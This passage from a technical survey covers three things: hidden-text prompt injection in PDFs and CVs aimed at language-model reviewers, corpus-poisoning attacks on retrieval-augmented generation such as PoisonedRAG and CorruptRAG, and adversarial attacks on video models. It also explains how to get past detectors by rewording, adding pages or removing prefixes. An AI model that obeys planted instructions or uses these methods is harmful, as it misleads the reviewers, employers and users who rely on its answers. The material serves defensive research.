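| Rendering plus OCR | Any difference between page and stored text | None, but OCR makes reading errors | Over 20 seconds |
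| PhantomLint (Murray) | Hidden text resembling known instructions | 0.09% of papers | 68 seconds |
| Rules plus language model (Zhang and colleagues) | Hidden text with any wording | About 0.18% of CVs | 1.35 seconds |
| Page images compared with text (Zhang and colleagues) | Extracted text that isn't visible | About 0.07% of CVs | 24.8 seconds |

Filters remove text that breaks a fixed rule, such as a minimum size. Liu and Jiang tested OpenDataLoader, an extraction program with a built-in filter. It stopped three of the eleven kinds of hidden text, and it isn't designed to catch false declarations or changes in reading order. The Kimi service mostly dropped whole hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible word, which can be enough to change a price or a date.

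A filter can also remove too much. Scanned documents often contain an invisible layer of recognised text so that people can search them. A filter that deleted all invisible text would remove this layer and leave a text-only model with nothing to read.

**Static scanning** inspects the structure of the file without drawing the page, which makes it very fast. Liu and Jiang's scanner flagged all 25 test files, but they had written each rule for the mismatch it was tested on, so this doesn't show how well the scanner would detect new kinds of mismatch. They also ran it on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of either group for false declarations or for hidden text. But it flagged 6.8% of the academic papers for font decoding, because the software that many scientists use to write papers often leaves out the table of letters. At that rate, a conference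 with 10,000 submissions would get about 680 such warnings. Liu and Jiang therefore recommend using the scanner to choose which files to examine more closely, not to reject files.

**Rendering plus OCR** discards the stored text and reads each page from an image, using OCR or a model that accepts images. False declarations, changes in stored order and missing font information then have no effect, because the model receives only what is on the page. This defence also works against invisible characters. Gemini 3's chat website seems to do this for short documents, and none of the 25 mismatches succeeded there.

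The protection worked only on shorter documents, so an attacker could get around it by adding pages. Liu and Jiang padded the test files with harmless pages and put the altered page at the end. All the attacks still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of the 25 succeeded at 120 pages. The service did not tell the user that it had changed how it read the file. Liu and Jiang think cost is a likely reason for the change, since every extra page has to be drawn and read.

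Even when a service renders every page and reads it with OCR, some hidden text may survive. Murray found that OCR could read nearly white text that people can't see on a white background. An author can also put any picture on a page, so if a vision model reads the page images, the author could add the pixel-level perturbations used against image classifiers.

A defender can compare the text extracted from a PDF with the text OCR reads from the rendered page, and raise an alarm if they differ. In principle this can reveal any mismatch without a separate rule for each kind, but OCR errors also produce differences. If OCR misreads one word in 500, an honest 5,000-word paper produces ten differences, while an attacker may need to change only one number. Ignoring small differences would let that attack through, but flagging them would raise an alarm on nearly every paper.

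PhantomLint avoids this by checking only suspicious passages. It first searches the extracted text for wording similar to any of ten typical phrases, such as "give a positive review". It then renders only that part of the page, reads it with OCR and checks whether the suspicious words are missing. In 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, it raised three alarms, all false. It also found the hidden instruction in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, most of them CVs and preprints.

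Those 113 documents are a fairly easy test, because Murray found many of them by searching for the same sort of phrases that PhantomLint looks for. PhantomLint would probably miss most of the hidden text in the hireEZ CVs, since a list of programming languages doesn't resemble an instruction. It would also miss a changed reading order, because it only checks whether words are missing from the page, not where they appear.

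An attacker can also disguise the wording of a hidden instruction. Collu and colleagues replaced some letters with look-alikes and split some keywords with hyphens. The unaltered instruction worked on GPT-4o in 93% of attempts, and the disguised versions in 79%. A search for exact phrases would miss them. Collu and colleagues didn't test PhantomLint, which matches phrases by similarity and might still recognise some disguised versions.

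The two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for CVs don't depend on such phrases. The first uses rules to find text that is tiny, faint or leaves almost no mark on the rendered page, then asks a language model whether someone hid it on purpose. Only about 2% of CVs reach the language model, so this detector costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV on average. The second gives a vision-language model the page images and the whole extracted text and asks which text isn't visible. It costs 1.3 cents per CV, or 134 times as much.

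The slower detector isn't clearly better. On the CVs that both could process, 93% of its alarms were correct, compared with 86% for the faster one. But the manual checks imply that it found about 77% of the cases that either detector caught, while the faster one found about 94%. The slower detector also sometimes reported visible text as hidden. About a quarter of the CVs in that dataset had no valid result from at least one detector, mainly because the slower one ran out of time on long documents, which an attacker could exploit by submitting a longer file.

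The rule-based detector looks for text that is hard to see, so it would miss a clearly printed word with a false declaration behind it. The vision-language model could in principle detect that the extracted word differs from the printed one. The CV study doesn't show how often it would do so, because almost all the cases in the study were ordinary hidden text.

**Looking for instructions in the extracted text** is an alternative that takes less computation and doesn't use the rendered page, but it works poorly on CVs. Zhang and colleagues tried three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 1% contained hidden text. Two found only 5% and 7% of the cases. The third found 87% but also flagged most of the other CVs. Only 0.9% of the CVs it flagged contained hidden text, so it did no better than picking CVs at random.

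Manuscripts contain more explicit instructions, and the method works better on them at first. Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek to look for manipulation before scoring a paper. It detected 99 of 100 attacks, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 for unaltered papers. But the average hides large errors in 25 papers that still scored more than 1.5 points too high and 17 that scored more than 1.5 points too low. Using a separate model call to find and delete the hidden text before the review reduced these counts to three and zero.

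They then ran an adaptive attack on the first version of this defence, using a language model to write instructions designed to avoid detection. The new instructions were weaker than the originals, but the detection rate fell from 99% to 24% and the average score rose to 8.11. Neither PhantomLint nor the CV detectors have had a comparable test. They should be harder to evade by rewording, because the reworded text would still be hidden.

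### Misleading text in plain view

Comparing the page with the extracted text can reveal an attack only if the two differ. An attacker can avoid detection by printing the instruction in normal type. Someone reading the page carefully could notice it, but many people use language models so that they don't have to read carefully, and they may miss a sentence in the middle of a long contract.

Instructions can manipulate a language model even when people can see them. Gharami and colleagues summarise a study by Lian and colleagues, who placed one plain sentence in Word files and uploaded them to seven language-model services. Such a sentence could suppress the answer, replace a summary or send the user elsewhere.

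PhantomLint is designed to ignore visible instructions because papers about prompt injection quote them, and Murray's own paper contains many. A detector that flagged every visible instruction would flag these papers too. If it exempted quotations, attackers could easily disguise their instructions as quotations.

False content in ordinary type is even harder to detect, because it needs no instruction. Zhang and colleagues could recognise a concealed list of skills only because it was concealed. They note that such lists look the same as legitimate CV content when read as plain text. If applicants put the same false claims in visible text, every detector in the table will pass them, and the employer will have to check the claims some other way.

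## Documents planted in a search collection

An attacker can mislead a search engine or a chatbot by writing a new document and adding it to the collection that the system searches, without altering any existing input. They might edit Wikipedia, publish a web page or save a file on a company's shared drive. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. Unlike poisoning training data, it leaves the models unchanged.

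Planting documents in a search collection has no close counterpart among attacks on image classifiers. A classifier labels each image separately, but a search system ranks millions of documents against each other, and a planted document only has to outrank the others. It also does not have to resemble an original, so a limit on changed pixels or words does not apply. The attack is limited instead by the number of documents the attacker can plant.

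Many search systems use dense retrieval. One neural network turns the query into a vector, and another (or the same one) turns each passage in the collection into a vector. The system scores each passage by comparing its vector with the query's, and returns the passages with the highest scores. The score is usually the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds the results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system then gives these passages to a language model, which uses them to answer the query. The user sees the answer and may never open the passages.

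### One passage that matches many queries

Suppose a search system scores passages by the dot product of their vectors with the query vector. Three queries have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96), and the collection contains one honest passage for each, with the same vector as its query. Each honest passage scores 1 on its own query. A planted passage at (0.8, 0.6), in the middle of the three, scores 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so it ties for first place on the second query and for second place on the other two. These scores also increase with the length of the passage's vector. If the attacker can double the planted vector to (1.6, 1.2), it scores 1.6, 2 and 1.6 and beats every honest passage on every query.

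Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, searched for such passages among real retrieval models. They looked for the passage a with the highest average score over a set Q of training queries:

maximise over a: (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a)

Here E_q and E_p are the networks that produce the query and passage vectors. The average of these dot products equals the dot product of E_p(a) and the average query vector, so the attacker has only one target, however many queries there are.

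The search starts from a real passage of 50 tokens and changes one token at a time. At each step it picks a position at random, uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, measures the actual score of each on a batch of 64 queries, and keeps the best. Zhong and colleagues repeated this step 5,000 times per passage. To make several passages, they grouped training queries with similar vectors and generated one passage for each group.

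They planted the results among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and tried queries that the search hadn't used. The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results:

| Retrieval model | 1 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained on web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
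| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on the same kind of query | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever was by far the easiest target. It was trained on unlabelled text, while the other four models were also trained on real questions paired with relevant passages. But with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every model in the table.

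The passages also worked on subjects they weren't made for. Fifty passages optimised on general-knowledge questions reached Contriever's top 20 for 94.1% of queries about finance, 90.0% of those about COVID-19 research and 76.1% in a collection of scientific papers. This is probably partly because the planted passages had unusually long vectors, which score well against any query vector pointing in roughly the same direction. The nearest image equivalent is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many pictures.

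This is a white-box attack, and passages made for one model rarely work on another. Those made for one version of Contriever succeeded against the other version on less than 0.5% of queries, and they never worked on a different family of models. They also had no effect on BM25, an older method that matches words instead of vectors. The attacker also needs many realistic queries. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assume access to a complete training set of queries.

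### Raising the rank of an existing page

An attacker who already has a page in the collection may want to move it up the results without changing its meaning, which makes the attack closer to TextFooler. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this by swapping words for synonyms, with access only to the order of the search results.

PRADA sends queries to the search system and trains a substitute model to imitate its rankings. The substitute's gradients show which words in the page most affect its rank and how their vectors should change to improve it. PRADA then swaps in the synonym whose vector is closest to the changed vector, checks the page's new rank on the real system, and keeps the swap only if the rank has improved.

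Wu and colleagues tested their attack, PRADA, on a ranking model based on BERT. They used 200 queries and, for each, nine pages ranked between 11th and 100th. PRADA raised 96.7% of the pages by changing 4.0% of their words, and 91.4% of short passages by changing 7.8%. A rise of a single place counted as a success, so these rates don't show how many pages reached the first screen of results.

Pasting in the query's words repeatedly worked about as well, raising the rank of 93.1% of pages and 99.5% of passages, but the repetition was obvious. Human judges believed that 85% of PRADA's pages were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the pages with repeated words. At its most sensitive setting, a spam filter caught 19.2% of PRADA's pages and 99.4% of the repetitive ones. PRADA's swaps changed the meaning somewhat. The judges gave them an average of 1.37 on a scale where 2 means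 fully consistent with the original and 1 means partly consistent.

### Planted text that must also change the answer

When a language model reads the search results, a page of gibberish that reaches the top may displace useful passages, but it won't make the model give a particular false answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval model must return it for the chosen question, and the language model must give the attacker's chosen answer when it reads that text.

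The attackers meet each condition with a separate piece of text. For the second condition, that the language model gives the false answer, they ask GPT-4 to write about 30 words supporting that answer. If the question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the false answer is Tim Cook, GPT-4 writes a short news item about Cook's move from Apple. The attackers check that a language model reading this item gives the false answer, and ask GPT-4 for another item if it doesn't. This takes about two attempts on average. For the first condition, that the search retrieves the planted text, they put the question itself in front of the item so that the text closely matches the question. This black-box version needs no access to the retrieval model or to the language model that answers the user.

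Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in the same collection of 2.7 million passages. The retrieval model returned five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 answered. Their comparison with other kinds of planted text shows that both conditions matter:

| Planted text | Planted share of retrieved texts | Chosen false answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
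| Optimised gibberish (Zhong and colleagues) | 99% | 1% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The false news item alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false news item | 96% | 97% |

The false item can work without the question in front of it, and on HotpotQA, another set of questions, it did so every time. The attack also succeeded 95% of the time on a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Other users would be unlikely to notice the attack, because the planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of unrelated questions and changed none of the answers.

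The 97% success rate comes from a setting that favours the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so nearly everything the language model received was planted. When the system retrieved 50 texts, of which about a tenth were planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The 41% success rate is compatible with this claim, because many of the roughly 45 other texts may not have contained the answer.

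The CorruptRAG attack needs only one planted text per question. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), the text presents the false answer as a correction, with wording such as "the latest data confirms". A model that reads all the passages together may then discount the genuine ones as out of date.

The language models that Zou and colleagues tested all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models may be more likely to reject planted passages. But a RAG system is meant to supply facts that the model lacks, so the model often has no basis for rejecting a plausible passage.

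### Filters for gibberish and for fluent text

The passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised are easy to recognise. One, aimed at basketball questions, contains the words "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull". A perplexity filter detects such text because a language model gives it low probability. To calculate perplexity, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, average these values, and raise e to the result. If the average is 3 for ordinary text and 8 for gibberish, their perplexities are about 20 and 3,000. Perplexity computed with GPT-2 separated the planted passages from real ones almost perfectly.

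An attacker can lower a passage's average surprise by adding ordinary text. With these figures, a passage of 10 gibberish tokens and 90 ordinary ones has an average surprise of 3.5 and a perplexity of only 33. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) points out that attackers would often use optimised text this way, as a prefix to a longer, fluent piece of misinformation. Text optimised with newer methods can also be harder to detect. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025), a perplexity filter easily recognised passages made with HotFlip but struggled to distinguish passages made with a newer method from normal documents.

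PoisonedRAG's black-box texts contain no gibberish. Kumar and Sahaym set a GPT-2 filter to flag about 1% of legitimate texts, and it missed all of PoisonedRAG's passages. GPT-2 tended to assign the planted passages somewhat lower probability than legitimate ones, so a stricter filter would catch some of them, but it would also remove many legitimate texts.

Other simple defences also work on one kind of text and fail on the other. Zhong and colleagues tried capping the length of passage vectors. In the example with three queries, this would shorten the planted passage's vector from (1.6, 1.2) to (0.8, 0.6), and the passage would no longer beat the honest ones. On Contriever, the cap cut the attack's success rate from 99.4% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the share of queries for which the system found a correct passage from 56.7% to 53.4%. PoisonedRAG, however, doesn't rely on long vectors.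 Its success rate was 99% when Zou and colleagues switched to cosine similarity, which ignores length.

Filtering out exact duplicates didn't lower PoisonedRAG's success rate either, because GPT-4 words each planted text differently. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered the rate only from 97% to 87%, because a planted text that repeats one wording of a question still resembles other wordings.

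More elaborate filters have much better reported results, but Kumar and Sahaym argue that many of them detect traces of how researchers build their test data. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every planted text. Of 21 published evaluations of defences, Kumar and Sahaym found at least eight that used planted texts with this feature. Five others used texts that stood out by their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-alarm rate for the setting they recommended.

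Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts and changed nothing else. The retrieval model still returned 93% of them. RAGuard, a filter from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), compares the perplexity of a text's two halves and checks whether its similarity to the query is abnormal. Its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3% after the deletion. Kumar and Sahaym had to rebuild RAGuard from its description, so the original might do somewhat better.

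Length had a similar effect on TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of similar texts among the results. It caught every planted text in a medical collection, but missed 82.7% after Kumar and Sahaym padded the texts to a normal length with shuffled words. The defences also removed many honest documents. Across four collections, RAGuard removed 9.8% of them, TrustRAG 24.4%, and a method that looks for contradictions between documents 42.0%. Kumar and Sahaym's own detector missed 97.7% of planted documents in an adaptive attack.

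The paper is a preprint and covers few collections, but its central test is simple and easy to repeat. An attacker would have good reason to leave out a prefix that makes the planted text easy to spot and is hardly needed for retrieval.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any one passage can influence the answer and doesn't try to recognise planted text. The language model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and the system then combines the answers.

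For a multiple-choice question, the system can take a vote among the passages it retrieves. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker controls one. If the nine honest passages give five votes for A and three for B, with one abstaining, the attacker can only raise B to four, so A wins whatever the planted passage contains. If the attacker controls two passages and the eight honest ones split five to three, B can tie with A, so A is no longer guaranteed to win. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones.

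Written answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. With the default settings and ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two to be kept. If "Fuji" appears only in the answer from one planted passage, it has a count of one and is discarded. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords.

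To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could push over the limit. They then run the model on every set of keywords that could remain and take the worst answer. This covers anything the attacker could write, because the planted text can affect the result only through the keyword counts. If more than about 15 keywords are borderline, there are too many sets to check, and they treat the proof as failed.

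RobustRAG's developers tested it with ten passages from Google Search per question, one of them planted in the attack tests. Without an attack, the language model Mistral-7B answered 71% of open questions about recent news correctly with RobustRAG and 69% with ordinary RAG. RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer to 38% of the open questions whatever the planted passage said, and to 71% of multiple-choice questions. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on the open questions, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time. RobustRAG gave it 15% of the time and answered 72% of the questions correctly. Neither of the two attacks they tried was designed to get around the defence, so RobustRAG's true robustness to a single planted passage on the open questions lies between 38% and 72%. Depending on the task and version, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

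The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero when they make up five of the ten. PoisonedRAG's usual five texts per question could be enough to defeat it if the system retrieves them all. A fact that only one honest passage mentions has no protection even against a single planted text. Questions that require combining facts from several passages are also a problem, because the model never sees those passages together. Nobody can compute the certificate for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and the honest passages. The 38% was measured on test questions, so a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is safe.

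Answering from each retrieved text separately and then taking a vote should work well against CorruptRAG, because a single text that claims to correct all the others still counts for only one vote. Later work has kept to this easier case of a single planted text. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines the model's internal representations of several small groups of texts, by default lets the attacker control one of eight retrieved texts (20%, rounded down).

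Xiang and colleagues consider it realistic to assume only a few planted passages in web search, where an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. That assumption is less convincing for a company's own files or an obscure question with few competing pages. Xiang and colleagues suggest removing some of the planted passages before RobustRAG answers, but the filters that could do this failed in Kumar and Sahaym's tests.

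A system can also check each document's source, which doesn't depend on the wording. It could, for instance, give each website or author only one vote, so that five texts from one account would count once. This works only if the attacker can't easily create more accounts or edit a source that the system already trusts. Zou and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Kumar and Sahaym list several defences that use source information, and they added a trust score for sources to their own detector. They don't count the score as evidence of detection, apparently because the source alone identified the planted documents in their test data.

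## Attacks that change only a few frames of a video

Video, unlike text, is made of pixels, so small numerical changes and gradients work much as they do on images. Video also has a time dimension and many more values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames has 4,816,896. The extra values help an attacker who can compute gradients, because there is more to change, but they make the search much larger for an attacker who can only send queries.

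Changing only a few frames can help both attackers by reducing the computation or search required and leaving fewer altered frames for a viewer to notice.

Most experiments use action-recognition models, which label a short clip with an activity such as bowling. The usual datasets are UCF-101 (13,320 clips of 101 actions), HMDB-51 (about 7,000 clips of 51 actions) and Kinetics-400 (about 240,000 clips of 400 actions).

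### How the models combine frames

One common design runs an image network on each frame separately and passes the results, in order, to a recurrent network such as an LSTM. The recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates after every frame.

The other common design uses 3D convolutions. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3D convolution's grid also covers several consecutive frames and slides along the clip, so it can respond to movement. For example, a grid with a weight of −1 on a pixel in one frame and +1 on the same pixel in the next gives zero if nothing changes and a nonzero value if an object moves past. I3D, one of the most widely tested models, is an image network with its flat grids extended across several frames.

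Recurrent and convolutional video models both give attackers an advantage they don't have with still images. In a recurrent network, changing one frame also affects how the model processes later frames. In a convolutional network, some frames can influence the output far more than others.

### Early frames in a recurrent network

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, describe their attack as the first on video models. It is a white-box attack. For a clip x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δₜ to each frame t that will

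minimise λ · Σₜ mₜ‖δₜ‖₂ − L(θ, x + m·δ, y)

The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty, so there is no fixed limit on the size of the change. The second term rewards a high loss, as in image attacks. The mask m is 1 for frames the attacker may change and 0 for the rest.

The L2,1 norm is the sum of the L2 lengths of the changes to each frame, and penalising it favours changes concentrated in a few frames. Suppose an attacker could change four frames by a length of 1 each, or one frame by a length of 2. The L2 norm of the change to the whole clip is 2 in both cases, but the L2,1 norm is 4 for the four smaller changes and 2 for the single larger one. If both options raise the loss equally, an attack that penalises the L2,1 norm will change only the one frame.

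When Wei and colleagues ran this search on a recurrent model, the changes shrank from frame to frame and almost vanished by the end of the clip. The model still gave wrong labels for the unaltered frames at the end, because its memory carried the effect forward. If a network kept 90% of its memory at each step, a change of 10 at the first frame would still amount to about 3.5 ten frames later. The effect fades, and in one of the paper's examples the model labelled the last four frames correctly again. But an early change can affect more frames than a late one, because it can carry into every frame that follows.

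They then used the mask to restrict the attack to the first few frames of 40-frame clips from UCF-101:

| Frames changed | Success rate | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Attacking fewer frames required larger changes but much less computation. Each search step took 2.9 seconds for all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds for one.

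A comparison between networks supports the explanation based on memory. When the first 20 frames were altered, the attack fooled two kinds of recurrent network with long memories on every clip, a simpler recurrent network on 95.2% of clips, and a network that just averages the frames on 87.3%.

### One frame in a convolutional network

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found in *Just One Moment* that convolutional models can be even easier to fool with a single frame, even though they have no running memory. They applied an iterative gradient attack to one frame at a time in 32-frame clips from Kinetics-400. On I3D, the attack worked far better on every fourth frame from frame 3 to frame 31 than on the frames between them.

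The first layers of I3D explain this pattern. The first convolution covers five frames and moves forward two frames at a time, and the next layer keeps only every second result, so the remaining results come from windows ending at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on. Within each window, the average sizes of the weights from first frame to last are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has about 59% of the total.

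SlowFast, another convolutional model, runs two networks side by side. One takes all 32 frames and the other takes every fourth, so eight frames go to both. Those eight were the most vulnerable. A third model, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its first layers, and its frames were all fairly vulnerable.

Hwang and colleagues then attacked only the most vulnerable frame for each model:

| Largest change per pixel value | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN |
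|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 73% | 60% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 90% | 79% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 98% | 97% |

At 8/255, a common budget for images, changing 1/32 of the clip fooled each model on more than 90% of clips. A universal perturbation, computed in advance from 1,500 clips and with a much larger budget of 32/255, fooled every model on more than 80% of new clips when added to one frame. The attacker must know where each clip begins, which they usually don't in a live stream.

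*Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues, 2021) introduces DeepSAVA, a white-box attack that moves pixels as well as changing their values. Each pixel in the altered frame takes its colour from a nearby point, so edges bend slightly and the frame looks a little shaky. The attack then adds ordinary noise.

L2 and L-infinity limits work poorly for such shifts, so DeepSAVA uses structural similarity instead. This score compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas, and equals 1 for identical pictures. DeepSAVA chooses the frame by trying one, recording how well the attack works, and using the results so far to decide which frame to try next. This gave the same success rates as trying every frame, and took 16 seconds per clip instead of 70.

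The paper reports 99.5% to 100% success against I3D with one altered frame. Its results on UCF-101 show how much each part of the attack contributed:

| Change to one frame | I3D | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, first frame | 10.1% | 52.8% |
| Moved pixels, first frame | 30.0% | 55.3% |
| Both, first frame | 47.6% | 56.2% |
| Both, chosen frame | 99.9% | 57.2% |

Choosing the right frame made a difference of more than 50 percentage points on I3D but almost none on the recurrent model, where the first frame was already a good choice.

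In their main test, Mu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the change. When they required a structural similarity of at least 0.96, the attack still fooled I3D on 96.2% of clips, but at 0.98 the rate fell to 35.4%. The near-perfect result therefore depends on allowing a somewhat visible distortion of the chosen frame.

Success rates also vary widely with the experimental set-up. The 2018 attack fooled I3D on 81% of clips in Hwang and colleagues' tests, but on only 10.1% in the test by Mu and colleagues, who limited it to changing the first frame in at most 100 steps.

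All of these models are convolutional or recurrent. Many newer video models are transformers, which cut a clip into small blocks and compare every block with every other. The vulnerable positions in I3D and SlowFast come from the way those networks skip and weight frames, so the same positions won't necessarily be vulnerable in a transformer. A transformer could still rely on some frames more than others, for example if each block spans two frames and the first layer gives most of the weight to one of them.

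An attacker or a developer could find a model's most vulnerable frame without gradients. Hwang and colleagues did this for each model by adding random noise to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough. For 32-frame clips, that takes about 3,200 queries.

### The cost of searching without gradients

A black-box attacker can estimate a gradient from pairs of queries. The attacker adds a random pattern to the clip in one query and subtracts it in the other. The difference between the two scores shows whether the pattern raises or lowers the loss. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its score difference, gives a rough estimate of the gradient.

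The gradient estimate becomes less accurate as the input grows. If the attacker tries k random patterns on an input with d values, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(k/d). With 48 patterns, the similarity is about 0.018 for an image and 0.003 for a 32-frame clip. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured 0.0030 for a search of this kind on video. Such an estimate can still be useful because tiny improvements add up over millions of values, but the attack needs many steps.

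Jiang and colleagues' own attack, V-BAD, uses perturbations from image models. At each step, it treats every frame as a separate picture and runs a white-box attack on public networks trained on ImageNet. This gives a pattern of increases and decreases for each frame's pixels. V-BAD then divides each frame into 64 patches and queries the video model to estimate how strongly to apply the pattern in each patch, and whether to reverse it. For a 32-frame clip, this reduces the number of unknowns in the search from 4.8 million to 2,048.

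V-BAD could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, or about 13/255. When any wrong label counted as success, it fooled I3D on every clip, using an average of 1,012 to 3,642 queries depending on the dataset. Against a recurrent model, it needed 197 to 784. Targeted attacks took 34,260 to 84,294 queries and succeeded on 93% to 100% of clips. Those query counts are within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that Jiang and colleagues cite for black-box attacks on images, even though a clip has far more pixel values than an image.

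### Why image perturbations help against video models

Attacks could plausibly transfer from image models to video models because the models share features. The recurrent model that V-BAD attacked applies an ImageNet network to each frame, and I3D's design extends an image network through time. Video frames also contain many of the same edges, textures and objects as photographs.

In a test on 20 kinds of action, attacks using random patterns needed an average of 107,499 queries and succeeded 95% of the time. Using patterns from a single image model reduced the average to 57,361 queries and raised the success rate to 100%. Combining three image models reduced the average further, to 49,797.

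On its own, however, the borrowed pattern had a cosine similarity of −0.0003 to the video model's gradient, which is no better than chance for an input of this size. The pattern probably points the right way in some patches and the wrong way in others, so these cancel out across the whole clip. Estimating a separate weight for each patch can correct this, and it raised the similarity to 0.0047. V-BAD therefore shows that image models can reduce the number of queries an attack needs, but it doesn't show that an attack on an image model will usually fool a video model without queries. Other researchers have since attacked video models by transfer from image models alone.

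### Choosing where to search

Another way to reduce the search is to change only the most useful parts of the clip. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that starts with a clip of a different action, which already has a wrong label, and gradually moves it towards the original. To decide which frames to change, the attack restores each frame to the original in turn. If the model still gives the wrong label with high confidence, the attack can leave that frame unchanged. This resembles the text attacks that start with a heavily altered sentence and put the original words back. The attack also restricts changes to visually prominent regions, usually the foreground.

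An untargeted attack on C3D, a convolutional model, needed a median of 17,998 queries on UCF-101 when it selected neither frames nor regions, 16,292 when it selected frames, and 12,940 when it selected both. For targeted attacks, selecting only frames raised the median from 207,945 to 313,229, because the selection itself took about 40% of the queries. Selecting regions as well lowered the median to 167,217.

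Restricting the attack to fewer frames saved little, partly because the method excluded few frames. The untargeted attack on C3D still altered about 13 of the 16 frames. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the changes, the attack altered fewer than three frames, but the average change within the altered area roughly doubled.

GEO-TRAP changes every frame but links the changes. According to *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (Wei, Wang and Yan, 2023), it uses geometric transformations to describe how the perturbation varies over time. Suppose an attacker used one noise pattern for a whole 32-frame clip and only shifted it from frame to frame. Each shift takes two numbers, so the search would have 150,590 unknowns, hardly more than for one image.

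The 2023 paper's own attack, AstFocus, selects frames and regions together. One small network chooses the frames and another chooses a square region in each. Both learn during the attack from how much each step narrows the gap between the attacked model's confidence in the correct label and its confidence in the next most likely one. The chosen frames and regions change at every step, so the final perturbation consists of many overlapping patches.

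In a test on 20 HMDB-51 clips, the attack without selecting frames or regions succeeded on 73.3% of clips with an average of 3,662 queries. AstFocus succeeded on all of them with an average of 2,227. Choosing frames and regions at random gave 86.7% and 2,632 queries, so about 70% of the query savings came just from working on a smaller part of the clip at each step.

The paper also compared AstFocus with earlier attacks on the same models and datasets. The table gives average queries and success rates for two of the twelve combinations:

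| Attack | C3D, UCF-101, any wrong label | C3D, UCF-101, targeted | SlowFast, Kinetics-400, any wrong label | SlowFast, Kinetics-400, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | 4,890 / 75% | 20,234 / 60% | 2,732 / 86% | 19,970 / 44% |
| Heuristic selection | 14,160 / 30% | Over the limit | 9,154 / 54% | Over the limit |
| GEO-TRAP | 7,045 / 75% | 17,340 / 77% | 1,646 / 94% | 9,594 / 86% |
| AstFocus | 4,224 / 90% | 13,470 / 88% | 851 / 100% | 7,572 / 98% |

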